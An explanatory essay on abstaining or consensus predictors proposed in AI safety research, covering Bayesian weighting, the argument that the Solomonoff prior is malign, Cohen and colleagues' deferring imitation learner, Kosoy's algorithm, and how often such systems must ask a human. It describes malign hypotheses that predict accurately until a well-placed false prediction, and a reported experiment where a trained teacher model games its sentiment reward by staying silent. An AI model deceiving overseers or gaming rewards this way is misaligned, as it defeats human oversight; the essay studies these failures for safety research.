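# The usefulness of abstaining predictors on new tasks

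## The agreement rule and the objection to it

An abstaining predictor gives a prediction only when it has enough support for one. AI safety researchers have proposed several such systems as a way to use powerful learned models without having to trust any one of them. In the version considered here, the system keeps many candidate models at once, acts to the extent that they agree, and leaves the rest of the decision to a human. People who accept that such a system would be safe may still doubt that it would be very useful. Candidate models tend to agree on routine matters and disagree on unprecedented ones, so the human could be left with most of the important decisions.

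### Bayesian predictors and malign hypotheses

Each candidate model is a hypothesis, meaning a complete rule for assigning probabilities to what comes next. A Bayesian predictor starts by giving every hypothesis a weight, called its prior, and the weights sum to one. After each observation, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. Suppose two hypotheses about a coin each have weight 0.5, and one gives heads a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, the products are 0.45 and 0.25, and the rescaled weights are 0.64 and 0.36. An ordinary Bayesian predictor forecasts the next toss by averaging the two hypotheses' probabilities using these weights.

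Current designs still draw on this old idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system whose central part estimates Bayesian probabilities for statements about the world. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent with a Bayesian prior over possible environments that passes control to a mentor, sometimes to explore and sometimes for safety.

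This leaves open which weights to begin with. A common answer is to favour simple hypotheses. The extreme version is the Solomonoff prior, which includes every program a universal computer could run and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes its two best-known defects: the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and no computer can calculate them exactly, though computable approximations exist.

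A collection that broad may include malign hypotheses, which predict well until a chosen moment and then give a false prediction in order to influence the world. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops an argument for this by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose the predictor has to forecast what a person will type next. One program simulates the person. Another simulates the universe and reads off the typing. A third simulates a different universe, with simpler laws, whose inhabitants have evolved, worked out that somebody elsewhere makes decisions with a prior like this one, and begun to simulate that person's world. The prior penalizes programs for their length but not their running time, and the third program could be short. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes might specify a universe that gives rise to such inhabitants, whereas the observations behind an important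 decision would contain about a million bytes. The inhabitants then have a reason to predict accurately until their program has gained enough weight, and to send one false prediction when it will change what people do.

A good average record does not protect against this failure, because the failure is not random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes such a turn as an "error" that can be carefully placed to do the most damage. Xu supposes that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth the trouble, in which case the simulated planners can put all their effort into that one. People disagree about how seriously to take this argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to think that it has no obvious logical flaw, listed many conditions it would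 need, and still guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

### The rule

One can insure against malign hypotheses without settling how common they are, by refusing to act on the word of any single hypothesis. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, gives the plain version. Take the hundred hypotheses with the most weight, or all those above some small weight such as 0.01%, or train a neural network a hundred times from different starting points. Output a prediction only if they agree on it. If they do not, ask for feedback, and use the answer to strike out whichever hypotheses were wrong. Now suppose that at least one hypothesis on the list is honest and never less accurate than the others. A malign hypothesis can then agree with the honest one, or it can spoil the agreement and block the output. It cannot get a false prediction through. (A related method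 for generative models, the subject of Adam Kalai's talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, likewise needs only one of its models to be safe.)

Demski's sketch leaves some details open, such as how close the agreement has to be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, fill them in for a predictor that imitates a human, the demonstrator. The system forecasts what the demonstrator would do and, when it is confident enough, does it. The environment never resets, as when a sales representative writes to clients and can't restart a relationship that has gone wrong for the sake of training.

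The system updates its weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. Its own actions teach it nothing about the demonstrator. At each step it ranks the hypotheses by weight and forms a top set, the hypotheses it will consult. A hypothesis *h* belongs to the top set if

weight of *h* ≥ α × (weight of *h* plus the weights of all hypotheses ranked above it).

The parameter α is a small number that the designers choose. The smaller it is, the less weight a hypothesis needs in order to count. For each possible action *a*, the system then takes the most reluctant estimate in the top set:

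chance that the system takes *a* itself = the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to *a*.

Because these are minima, they usually add up to less than one. The remainder is the chance of deferring:

chance of deferring = 1 − (sum of the minima over all actions).

When the system defers, the demonstrator makes the choice, and that choice becomes data.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Three hypotheses, A, B and C, are in the top set, and the demonstrator has two possible actions.

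| Hypothesis | Familiar case: action 1, action 2 | New case: action 1, action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| B | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| C | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Lowest | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Chance of deferring | 0.1 | 0.7 |

On the familiar case the minima sum to 0.9, so the system acts 90% of the time. On the new case they sum to 0.3, so it defers 70% of the time. With only two actions, the chance of deferring is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that hypotheses in the top set give to action 1. C doesn't change this gap on the new case, and fifty more hypotheses wouldn't either if their probabilities for action 1 all fell between A's and B's.

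Suppose hypotheses A, B and C have weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and α is 0.05. B ranks last, but it is included because it has a tenth of the total weight, which is more than α. If the system defers on the new case and the demonstrator takes action 1, the weights become roughly 0.76, 0.03 and 0.21. B is now below 0.05 and drops out. When the same case recurs, the minima are 0.5 and 0.1, so the chance of deferring has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4.

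It may also have discarded the true hypothesis. If B was the correct account of the demonstrator, action 1 had a one-in-five chance of occurring and happened to occur. This risk is the reason for the advice to keep α very low. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays in the top set for the whole life of the system with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its starting weight. If B is true, *w* is 0.1, so an α of 0.05 guarantees only a 50% chance, while an α of 0.0001 guarantees 99.9%. In practice, nobody knows *w*, and the paper offers no general way to estimate it.

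As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, it holds a veto. If the demonstrator would never take some action, the true hypothesis gives it probability zero, the minimum is zero, and the system never takes it, however much weight stands behind the hypotheses that favour it. If the demonstrator would take it one time in a hundred, the system will take it of its own accord at most one time in a hundred. (The demonstrator may also pick it after a deferral, so the total can come to somewhat more than the demonstrator's own rate, though never to more than double at any one step.)

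The same minimum makes the system very cautious. In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator is a travel agent who tells a restaurant team which of four features to look for on behalf of three fussy clients. The system considers about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits, with α set at 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps, one hypothesis about the second client's tastes had almost all the weight, and it gave a particular combination of features a probability of 2/9. The system itself would choose that combination with a probability of only 1/9, because a rival hypothesis with a weight of about one in four million was still in the top set and gave the combination that lower probability.

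Cohen and colleagues derive their main result from these pieces. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. Requests for help also become rarer over time. The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those the system considers. It also assumes a safe human fallback, since it ensures only that outcomes will be about as good as they would have been under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues think the first assumption is infeasible in many real settings. Even if both assumptions hold, it is still unclear whether anyone would want to use the system.

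### The objection

The objection starts from the right-hand column of the table. Past data have already ruled out most of the hypotheses that would disagree about familiar decisions, but they have done little to distinguish between hypotheses about unprecedented ones. In those cases, a single disagreeing hypothesis with just enough weight can stop the system from acting. Many of the decisions for which people would most want a powerful predictor are unprecedented, such as how to treat a new disease or respond to a new kind of attack on a power grid. So, according to the objection, the system would defer on most of the decisions that matter, and it would be safe largely because it did little of consequence.

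A commenter on Cohen's announcement of the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), illustrated the objection with an example. In the example, there are *N* hypotheses, one of which is correct, and *N* decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses support the same catastrophic choice. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis rejects the right choice and the rest support it. Every decision therefore splits the hypotheses *N* − 1 to one, and the system can't tell whether the one hypothesis that differs from the rest is the correct one. It must ask the human all *N* times, so the human ends up making every risky decision.

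The commenter was concerned about the number of questions and deliberately chose a worst case. Cohen accepted the conclusion, with a small correction to the symmetry, but found the case preposterous as a model of the real world, where a typical observation would eliminate a large share of the wrong hypotheses at once. That is a strong reply to the claim that the system must ask constantly, but a weaker one to the claim that it will ask at the wrong moments for its users. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Cohen describes the requests as infrequent but well-timed, because the system needs no help while the malign hypotheses agree with the others and asks for it when they disagree. This timing is exactly right for safety, but if malign hypotheses disagree only when the most important decisions arise, the system will leave those decisions to the human.

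The rest of the objection concerns competition from other systems. Another commenter pointed out that an imitator cannot do much better than the person it imitates, so if any other approach produced superhuman results, imitation would be uncompetitive and there would be a "massive incentive to ditch it". The remark was about imitation in general, but it also applies to deferral, except that people could respond to the incentive by raising α instead of abandoning the system. In the three-hypothesis example, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 excludes B from the start. The chance of deferring on the new case drops from 0.7 to 0.4 before the system has asked any questions, and on the familiar case it drops from 0.1 to 0.05. The customer sees the same product, but faster. If B was the honest hypothesis, its veto is gone, and the system's everyday behaviour might not reveal the loss.

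This second claim depends on the first, because a developer gains by loosening the rule only if deferral has a downside worth avoiding. Whether it does depends on what one counts as a downside.

### Four measures of usefulness

People on both sides of this argument conflate four quantities. The simplest is the share of decisions deferred, which is the average chance of deferring across all decisions. The remaining share, on which the system acts without deferring, is its coverage. The share of value deferred weights each decision by what is at stake in it. Demski proposes an importance-weighted measure of accuracy because a guarantee of very few errors still allows one at a very important time, and deferrals should be weighted by importance for the same reason.

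The two can differ widely. Suppose a system faces 1,000 decisions, 990 of them like the familiar case above and 10 like the new one. It will defer about 99 times on the familiar decisions and 7 times on the new ones, or 106 times in all, for a coverage of 89%. If each familiar decision is worth 1 unit and each new one 1,000, the deferred decisions account for 7,099 of the 10,990 units at stake, or 65%. A report that the system rarely defers and a complaint that it defers most of what matters could both be accurate.

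A deferred decision can still yield value, however. The loss per deferral is the difference between what the decision would have yielded had the system acted well and what it yields once a human takes over, after subtracting the human's time. If the demonstrator is available and chooses just as well, and each request takes 1 unit of working time, the year's deferrals lose 106 units, about 1% of the total. If waiting for an answer loses half the value of each new decision, the seven deferrals on new cases alone lose 3,500 units, nearly a third of the total. A deferral can also be worse than an ordinary mistake, as with Demski's hypothetical self-driving car that asks for feedback just as it needs to swerve.

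The last measure compares the predictor with a rival system, and it is the one that bears on competition. It includes both the losses from deferral and the extra computation, which Demski puts at roughly a hundredfold slowdown for a hundred neural networks. The result depends on the rival. If the alternative is a human making all 1,000 decisions unaided, a predictor that takes over 894 of them saves an enormous amount of work, even if the human still handles most of the big ones. But the same predictor may be a third less productive than an unrestricted system that acts on all 1,000 at once, even before counting the extra computation. Counting the disasters that the unrestricted system risks would change that comparison again, but a buyer who would not bear the losses from them has little reason to do so.

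## When a new situation makes the hypotheses disagree

Hypotheses often agree about an unprecedented situation, contrary to the objection's premise. Suppose a predictor has watched a bookkeeper add thousands of pairs of eight-digit numbers, and the next pair is a new one, 48,213,907 and 70,965,522. If every hypothesis that survived the earlier sums works by carrying digits from column to column, they all predict 119,179,429 and the system acts alone. A hypothesis that only stored old answers would have failed at the first sum it had not stored.

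The hypotheses can also disagree about a case that looks ordinary. Suppose a loan officer has approved every request below $10,000 and refused every request above $20,000. A request for $15,000 looks much like the rest, but the record fits any cut-off between $10,000 and $20,000. Hypotheses with a cut-off below $15,000 predict a refusal and the others predict an approval, so the system defers. If the officer approves the loan, that rules out the lower cut-offs, and the system can approve the next request for $14,000 without help.

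The system defers when the hypotheses that still fit the past data disagree in a way that affects the current decision. How strange a case looks to a person is only a rough guide to whether the system will defer, because a case can look new when the data already determine the answer, or look familiar when they don't.

How often the system defers also depends on how its designers build the hypotheses. In the travel-agent example, each hypothesis has separate probabilities for each of the three clients, so a thousand recommendations for the first client carry no information about the third. For every feature of a restaurant, a hypothesis sets the chance that the client wants it at 1/3, 2/3 or 1. When the third client first asks for a restaurant, for each of the four features, some hypothesis in the top set makes it certain, so any combination that lacks a feature has a minimum probability of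 zero. The combination with all four features has a minimum of (1/3)⁴, or 1/81, so the system defers with probability 80/81. A human assistant would guess that fussy clients of the same agency have something in common, and the system could too if its hypotheses allowed for shared tastes.

### Variants that differ on one untested case

With a broad enough collection of hypotheses, agreement is harder to get than the bookkeeper's sum suggests. This conclusion comes from a short calculation based on the rule, not from measurements of a real system. The calculation assumes the Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length. Cohen and colleagues also give this prior as an example in their 2022 paper on imitation.

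Call the leading hypothesis H, and suppose it has nearly all the weight. Now write a variant that copies H except on one kind of case that has not come up yet, where it predicts something else. The variant is longer than H by however many bits it takes to name that kind of case and the different prediction. If that takes *k* bits, the variant starts with 2⁻ᵏ times H's weight. H and the variant have given the same probabilities to everything the demonstrator has done so far, so every update has multiplied both weights by the same number, and the ratio between them is still 2⁻ᵏ. The variant is in the top set as long as

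2⁻ᵏ ≥ α, which means *k* ≤ log₂(1/α).

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, as in the travel-agent example, the limit is about 46 bits. If H has only half the total weight, the limit is one bit lower. Every tenfold cut in α adds another 3.3 bits. Forty-six bits is less than six typed characters take up, but enough to pick one item out of 70 trillion. Specifying a particular day in the next hundred years takes about 15 bits. If H's own code already distinguishes known diseases from unknown ones, a variant can reuse that distinction with very few extra bits.

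One such variant can be enough to make the system certain to defer. If H gives probability 1 to the demonstrator taking action 1 and the variant gives it probability 0, then every action has a minimum probability of 0. If H instead gives the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it takes two variants, one that rules out action 1 and one that rules out action 2. The two variants are about equally long, so if one is in the top set, the other probably is too.

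The travel-agent example cannot show this effect, because each of its half-million hypotheses gives a client the same probabilities forever. There is no hypothesis in which, for example, the second client stops caring about Michelin stars after her birthday.

A single answer from the demonstrator removes a variant of this kind. The variant gave zero probability to what the demonstrator then did, so its weight falls to zero, as does the weight of every other variant that made the same mistake. A variant that gives the action a probability of one half would lose only half its weight each time, but it would also block the system only half the time. How many answers it takes to remove all the variants is a separate question.

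A variant also has to identify its case in few bits. Writing down the two numbers in the bookkeeper's new sum takes about 53 bits, which is over the limit, but a variant could instead identify the sum by its place in the sequence, and the number of the millionth decision takes only 20 bits. If the remaining 26 bits are enough for the instruction to answer differently, the system will defer on a routine addition, and the same is true for each of the first million decisions. With an α this small and hypotheses this varied, the system would defer on much more than unprecedented cases.

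A larger α brings back the pattern that the objection describes. At α = 0.0001, the limit is 13 bits, which is too few to specify an arbitrary decision among a million but might be enough to specify "the first patient with an unknown virus" if H already contains the idea. The variants would then affect conspicuously new decisions but not routine ones.

Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator make the first *N* decisions alone, then using the resulting weights as the starting weights. The true hypothesis should have gained weight by then, which would allow a larger α. But this helps only if the true hypothesis is H or has a similar weight. Real people make exceptions that have not come up yet. A doctor may follow the usual protocol with everyone except patients who have one rare allergy. If no such patient has appeared, the true hypothesis about the doctor is one of the variants.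 It has the same low weight as false variants of the same length, so no choice of α will keep it and drop them.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses this kind of variant as a safety feature. Its agent seeks reward instead of imitating. The agent considers the most probable world models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches β, and looks for the plan with the best worst case among them. It defers to a human mentor when the mentor might do much better or when every plan is worth nothing in the worst case. For any event that has never happened, there is a model identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Past data fits both models equally well. If β is high enough to include the model in which reward stops, causing the event is worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent does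 something else or defers.

The β required can be extremely close to 1. Suppose this model has about a billionth (2⁻³⁰) of the true model's weight, and the true model starts with half the total. For the theorem to guarantee with 99% probability that the agent will never be the first to cause the event, the models left out can hold no more than about five trillionths of the belief.

The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, provided the models can compute quickly enough whether the event has occurred. Such events may include the first release of a deadly virus and the first use of a cure. With enough pessimism, the agent leaves both to the mentor. It can still do better than the mentor when choosing among actions that have precedent. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.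 In a post announcing the result, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that it was not clear to him how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. He also guessed that sensible behaviour would need far less pessimism than the theorem requires.

### Bayesian imitators in novel situations

An imitator that averages its hypotheses never has to defer, but the same variants cause it a different problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied this in connection with a common way of training language models. Developers start with a base model that imitates human text. They then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the actions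 the agent takes, of

log (agent's probability of the action ÷ base model's probability of the action).

If an agent is certain to take an action that the base model gives a 1 in 1,024 chance, the penalty is 10 bits. If the base model imitated a person perfectly, the penalty would be infinite for anything the person would never do.

A Bayesian imitator cannot rule such conduct out after a novel event. For each of its hypotheses, there is a variant that copies it until the event and from then on does whatever earns close to the maximum reward. If the variants are *k* bits longer than the originals, at least a 2⁻ᵏ share of the imitator's weight supports this change of behaviour. The agent can wait for the event, switch, and pay about *k* bits for everything it does afterwards. Up to a change of units, the bound that Cohen and colleagues prove is

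penalty < *d* + K(*U*) + K(*E*) + K(*v*ξ).

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, *U* is the agent's goal, *E* is the event, and *v* is the score the agent wants to reach. The probability the imitator gave to the history so far is ξ, and *d* is a small constant that covers the code for finding a plan. The bound does not depend on how safe the demonstrator was or on how long the agent runs.

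More demonstrations barely help. They use up the simple events, so the next novel one takes longer to describe, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month with the simplest one in their second month of life. They also point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. For a consensus predictor, there will always be more surprises that can be described briefly, although the waits between them may become very long.

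They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. Mixtral was the base model and also played a student, while the agent played a teacher. A separate program scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent received the score as its reward. The agent had a total penalty budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for each conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

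With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. Most of the penalty came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little. With 10 nats, the teacher could not stay silent reliably, but it used almost all 10 getting as close as it could. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons.

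With a budget of 10 nats, training can make a model always do something that the base model would do about once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, Mixtral gave this simple pattern a higher probability than human behaviour warrants, and training led the model to adopt it.

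This experiment supports only part of the argument. Nothing unprecedented happened in the conversations, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best way to earn reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also used a single base model, so it can't measure how often separate hypotheses would disagree about a new case. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, still described the systems of the time as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

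Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use the consensus predictor as the base model. While the true hypothesis is in the top set, the consensus predictor never gives an action more probability than the true hypothesis does, so a penalty for straying from the consensus predictor is at least as strict as a penalty for straying from the demonstrator. The variants, which previously added probability to the agent's options, now remove it. Cohen and colleagues note that in an extreme case the predictor could give every action a probability of zero, and the agent could then only refuse to act and, ideally, ask for help. The variants in the earlier calculation produce this case. Cohen and colleagues accept that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback, and they describe their proposal as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". They could not test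 it because nobody knew how to approximate the predictor with a practical amount of computing.

### Predicting a person in new circumstances

All these results rely on hypotheses that most people would find contrived. Cohen and Hutter made a similar complaint themselves in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They considered a model that predicts human behaviour in most contexts but perfectly optimal pursuit of some goal in a few special ones, and called it "curiously cumbersome". The natural intuition is that a good model of a person captures how she thinks, so it should predict her in new circumstances as well as in old ones. Someone who has seen a doctor handle forty diseases can predict much of what she would do about the forty-first, such as isolate the patient, order tests and telephone a specialist.

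Cohen and Hutter argue that cumbersome hypotheses are very unlikely to be true, which is a better defence of an ordinary predictor than of a consensus predictor. A cumbersome hypothesis is a long one, and if it is 40 bits longer than the leading hypothesis, an averaging predictor gives it about a trillionth of the influence. Under the consensus rule, the same hypothesis can make the predictor abstain just by disagreeing with the others, if α is small enough to let it into the top set. It is therefore reasonable to expect such hypotheses to stop the system even if they are very unlikely to be true.

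A theorem also supports the optimistic intuition. In their 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter proved that if the true model is among those considered, all the models in the top set eventually come to agree with it about the entire future. They didn't estimate how long this takes. They also measured disagreement by the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any future event. Suppose two models differ only in what they predict after an accident that both give a one-in-a-million chance. By this measure they disagree by at most one in a million, even though they may disagree completely about what comes next if the accident happens.

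LessWrong readers discussing *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* disagreed about how far a person's behaviour extrapolates. One argued that if past rewards are a reasonable guide to reward in a new situation, past behaviour is probably a reasonable guide to normal behaviour there. Another thought that reward extrapolates further, and would happily give a high reward for curing malaria even if the intermediate steps made no sense as things that reader might do. An imitator's hypotheses would be unlikely to agree on those steps.

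In an exchange with Cohen about the *Prospectus*, Demski gave an example that favours disagreement. A system is learning to imitate Sally, who has opinions about flowers, butter, salt and many other small things, and nobody could infer any of them from the others. After a while, the hundred best hypotheses all predict Sally well in typical situations, but each contains a different lucky guess. An honest hypothesis happens to be right about flowers, and a malign one about butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a huge part of Sally's life. The honest hypothesis loses so much weight that it falls out of the top hundred, and if the remaining hypotheses are all malign, they can agree on a false prediction.

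Demski was worried about safety, but the example also bears on usefulness. Until Sally reveals her opinion of butter, the hypotheses will disagree about it, however much the system has learned about her opinion of flowers. Cohen replied that each lucky guess should appear in both an honest and a malign hypothesis, so the arrival of butter would not favour the malign ones. He added that a capable system could easily combine a hypothesis that is right about butter with one that is right about flowers. That helps once Sally has revealed both opinions, but the system would still be right to ask about an opinion she has never expressed.

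Both intuitions can hold within a single decision. The doctor's habits make it fairly clear that she would isolate the patient and order tests. If she must then choose between two drugs and nothing in her record favours either, her choice is like Sally's opinion of butter. A consensus predictor with a modest range of hypotheses could carry out the first steps and defer on the drug. The first steps could still be wrong, since hypotheses that share a mistake will agree on it. If the predictor included every short variant and used a tiny α, it might defer on the first steps as well.

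A group of separately trained neural networks, as in Demski's sketch, would probably contain few of the contrived variants and would defer less often in new situations. But it might lack the one hypothesis that was right there. In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues called an ensemble a possible step in the right direction, but they were reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

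## How often the predictor has to ask

Each answer from the demonstrator takes weight away from the hypotheses that predicted something else, so a consensus predictor should ask less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this. Write *q*ₜ for the system's chance of deferring at step *t*, |A| for the number of possible actions, and *w* for the starting weight of the true hypothesis. Then

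expected value of (*q*₁³ + *q*₂³ + *q*₃³ + …) ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/*w* + 12).

The sum covers the system's whole lifetime, and the right-hand side is a fixed number. If the system kept a 10% chance of deferring forever, every step would add 0.001 to the sum, which would eventually exceed any fixed number, so the chance of deferring has to fall.

The chance of deferring can fall slowly, because cubing a small chance makes it tiny. Suppose the chance at step *t* is 1/√*t*. The cubes add up to only about 2.6 over infinitely many steps, which is always within the bound. But the expected number of requests is about 2,000 in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first hundred million. Such a system asks less and less often but never stops, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem allows infinitely many requests. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*,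 Cohen wrote that he thinks about the long-run percentage of steps with a request, not the total. By that measure, 2,000 requests in a million steps is a light burden, at 0.2%.

The same theorem limits the expected number of requests in any finite period. If *B* is the right-hand side of the bound, Hölder's inequality implies that the expected number of requests in the first *T* steps is at most *B*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3), so the average rate is at most the cube root of *B*/*T*. This guarantees a rate of 1% or less only if *T* is at least a million times *B*.

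*B* is usually enormous. Cutting α by a factor of ten multiplies *B* by a thousand. Since α has to be well below *w*, a hypothesis class that gives the truth half as much weight needs an α half as large, which makes *B* about sixteen times bigger. The error bound for an ordinary Bayesian predictor grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on *w* a weakness of their approach and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

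### The travel-agent experiment

The travel-agent example shows how far the theorem's bound can be from the actual number of requests for help. Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds, using 531,441 (3¹²) hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. It asked for help an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run.

No client quit in any of the runs, although these clients quit easily. A client quits once the recommendations she receives fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than her own. If she always wants a Michelin star, recommending one restaurant without a star is enough to make her quit.

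The imitator asked on about 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation, making about 487 requests in about 12,288 such steps. Its rate over all 32,768 steps was only 1.5% because no client needs anything on the other five-eighths, and every hypothesis predicts that the demonstrator will do nothing on those steps.

The theorem guarantees nothing in this case. There are 17 possible actions (16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing), and if all the hypotheses start with equal weight, *B* is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Even a system that asked at every step would have a sum of only 32,768. The run would have to last more than 10⁵¹ steps before the theorem ruled out asking half the time.

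A rough calculation gets much closer to the observed number. Suppose a client wants some feature one time in three, and a rival hypothesis puts it at two times in three. The rival's weight relative to the true hypothesis doubles each time the demonstrator includes the feature and halves each time she leaves it out. She leaves it out twice as often as she includes it, so the rival loses an average of a third of a bit per answer. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the rival has to lose about 46 bits to leave the top set, which takes about 140 answers. The system has to keep asking about a client until the slowest of the four features is settled, which might take 160 or 170 answers, or about 500 for three clients.

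In this example, the number of requests for help grows with the logarithm of 1/α, not with its cube. Raising α to 10⁻⁷ would avoid somewhat less than half of them. The predictor also stops asking once a single hypothesis is left in the top set, because no other hypothesis there can disagree with it. A run a hundred times as long would therefore need hardly any more help. The example is favourable, though, because every answer about a client bears on all her later requests.

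### Eliminating hypotheses one at a time

The commenter Paul Christiano proposed the case in which *N* hypotheses force *N* questions. Nearly every answer in that case eliminates only one hypothesis, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/*w*. With 531,441 equally weighted hypotheses, the predictor would ask about half a million questions, roughly a thousand times as many as the travel agent had to answer. Christiano thought that the true hypothesis about a real person probably has a weight below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴, which would require more questions than anyone could ask. Cohen agreed that the dependence on *w* can't be better than 1/*w* in general and said that his own bound was worse.

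Learning theory calls this kind of problem "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. The learner must either predict correctly or reply "I don't know", and it sees the right answer only after the second kind of reply. Suppose there are *N* hypotheses that each make definite predictions, and one is true. A learner that predicts only when all the surviving hypotheses agree is never wrong. The answer it sees after each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it gives that reply at most *N* − 1 times. (In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski remarks that people sometimes use the name KWIK for this consensus algorithm.) Christiano's case shows that a learner that must never be wrong can't do much better in general.

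Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces how often the predictor has to abstain. With 2²⁰ hypotheses (about a million), a predictor that always follows the majority never has to abstain and makes at most 20 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

A learner can also combine the two methods and allow itself one mistake. It asks whenever the smaller side has at least 1,024 hypotheses, and otherwise follows the larger side. Each answer eliminates at least 1,024 hypotheses, so it asks at most 1,024 of these questions. If it follows the larger side and is wrong, at most 1,023 hypotheses survive. From then on it can predict only when all the survivors agree, which requires at most 1,022 more questions. Allowing one mistake reduces the worst case from about a million questions to about 2,000.

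This tradeoff works well when mistakes are tolerable and the learner finds out about them. But a malign hypothesis can do its harm through a single mistake, so a predictor that has to guard against malign hypotheses can't simply be allowed to make one.

### Kosoy's algorithm

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied to Christiano with an algorithm that tries to exclude only the dangerous mistakes. It assumes that the malign hypotheses have a total starting weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a starting weight of at least δ. It also assumes that there are two possible actions and that every hypothesis makes definite predictions. The system first discards every hypothesis with a starting weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the starting weights of the surviving hypotheses that support each action. It acts if all the surviving hypotheses support the same action or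 if one action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε. Otherwise, it asks.

If one side leads by more than ε, removing all the malign hypotheses would not change which side is ahead, because together they don't have enough weight to create that lead.

The number of questions has two parts. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the system asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. That can happen about log₂(1/ε) times before the surviving weight falls to around ε. After that, an answer might eliminate only one hypothesis, but each hypothesis weighs at least δ, so at most about ε/δ answers remain. The total is roughly

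log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 2⁻¹⁰ and δ = 2⁻²⁰, the formula gives 10 + 1,024 = 1,034 questions. A rule requiring unanimity could need about a million with the same δ. In Christiano's case, bad hypotheses have almost all the weight, so ε is close to 1 and the formula gives about *N* questions again.

Kosoy's rule asks less often than the consensus rule partly because the true hypothesis can no longer block a prediction. When the doctor who makes an exception for one rare allergy first meets a patient with it, a large majority of hypotheses, all non-malign, predicts the usual protocol. The consensus rule would defer if the true hypothesis was in the top set, but Kosoy's rule would treat the patient as if the allergy did not exist. Kosoy assumed that any predictor built from non-malign hypotheses is safe and said that this needed a formal justification. Elsewhere in the discussion, Kosoy noted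 that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless hypothesis.

Christiano accepted that the algorithm settled the number of questions for a Bayesian predictor and a human who always acts the same way in the same circumstances. If the human's choices are partly random, malign hypotheses can shift probabilities slightly instead of making outright errors, and Christiano expected the second part of the count to become about (ε/δ)². In the worked example, this would raise 1,024 questions to about a million. Cohen was also a little wary of extending the argument to random choices, because probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum, as the request probabilities of 1/√*t* do.

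### The size of ε/δ

Christiano thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Asking 2¹⁰⁰ questions at one per second would take about 40 billion trillion years. A small difference in length between two models is enough to produce a ratio this large. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to write down, the ratio reaches 2¹⁰⁰ when the best malign model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one. That is a difference of one part in ten billion, and Christiano said it would be surprising if the two lengths were closer than that.

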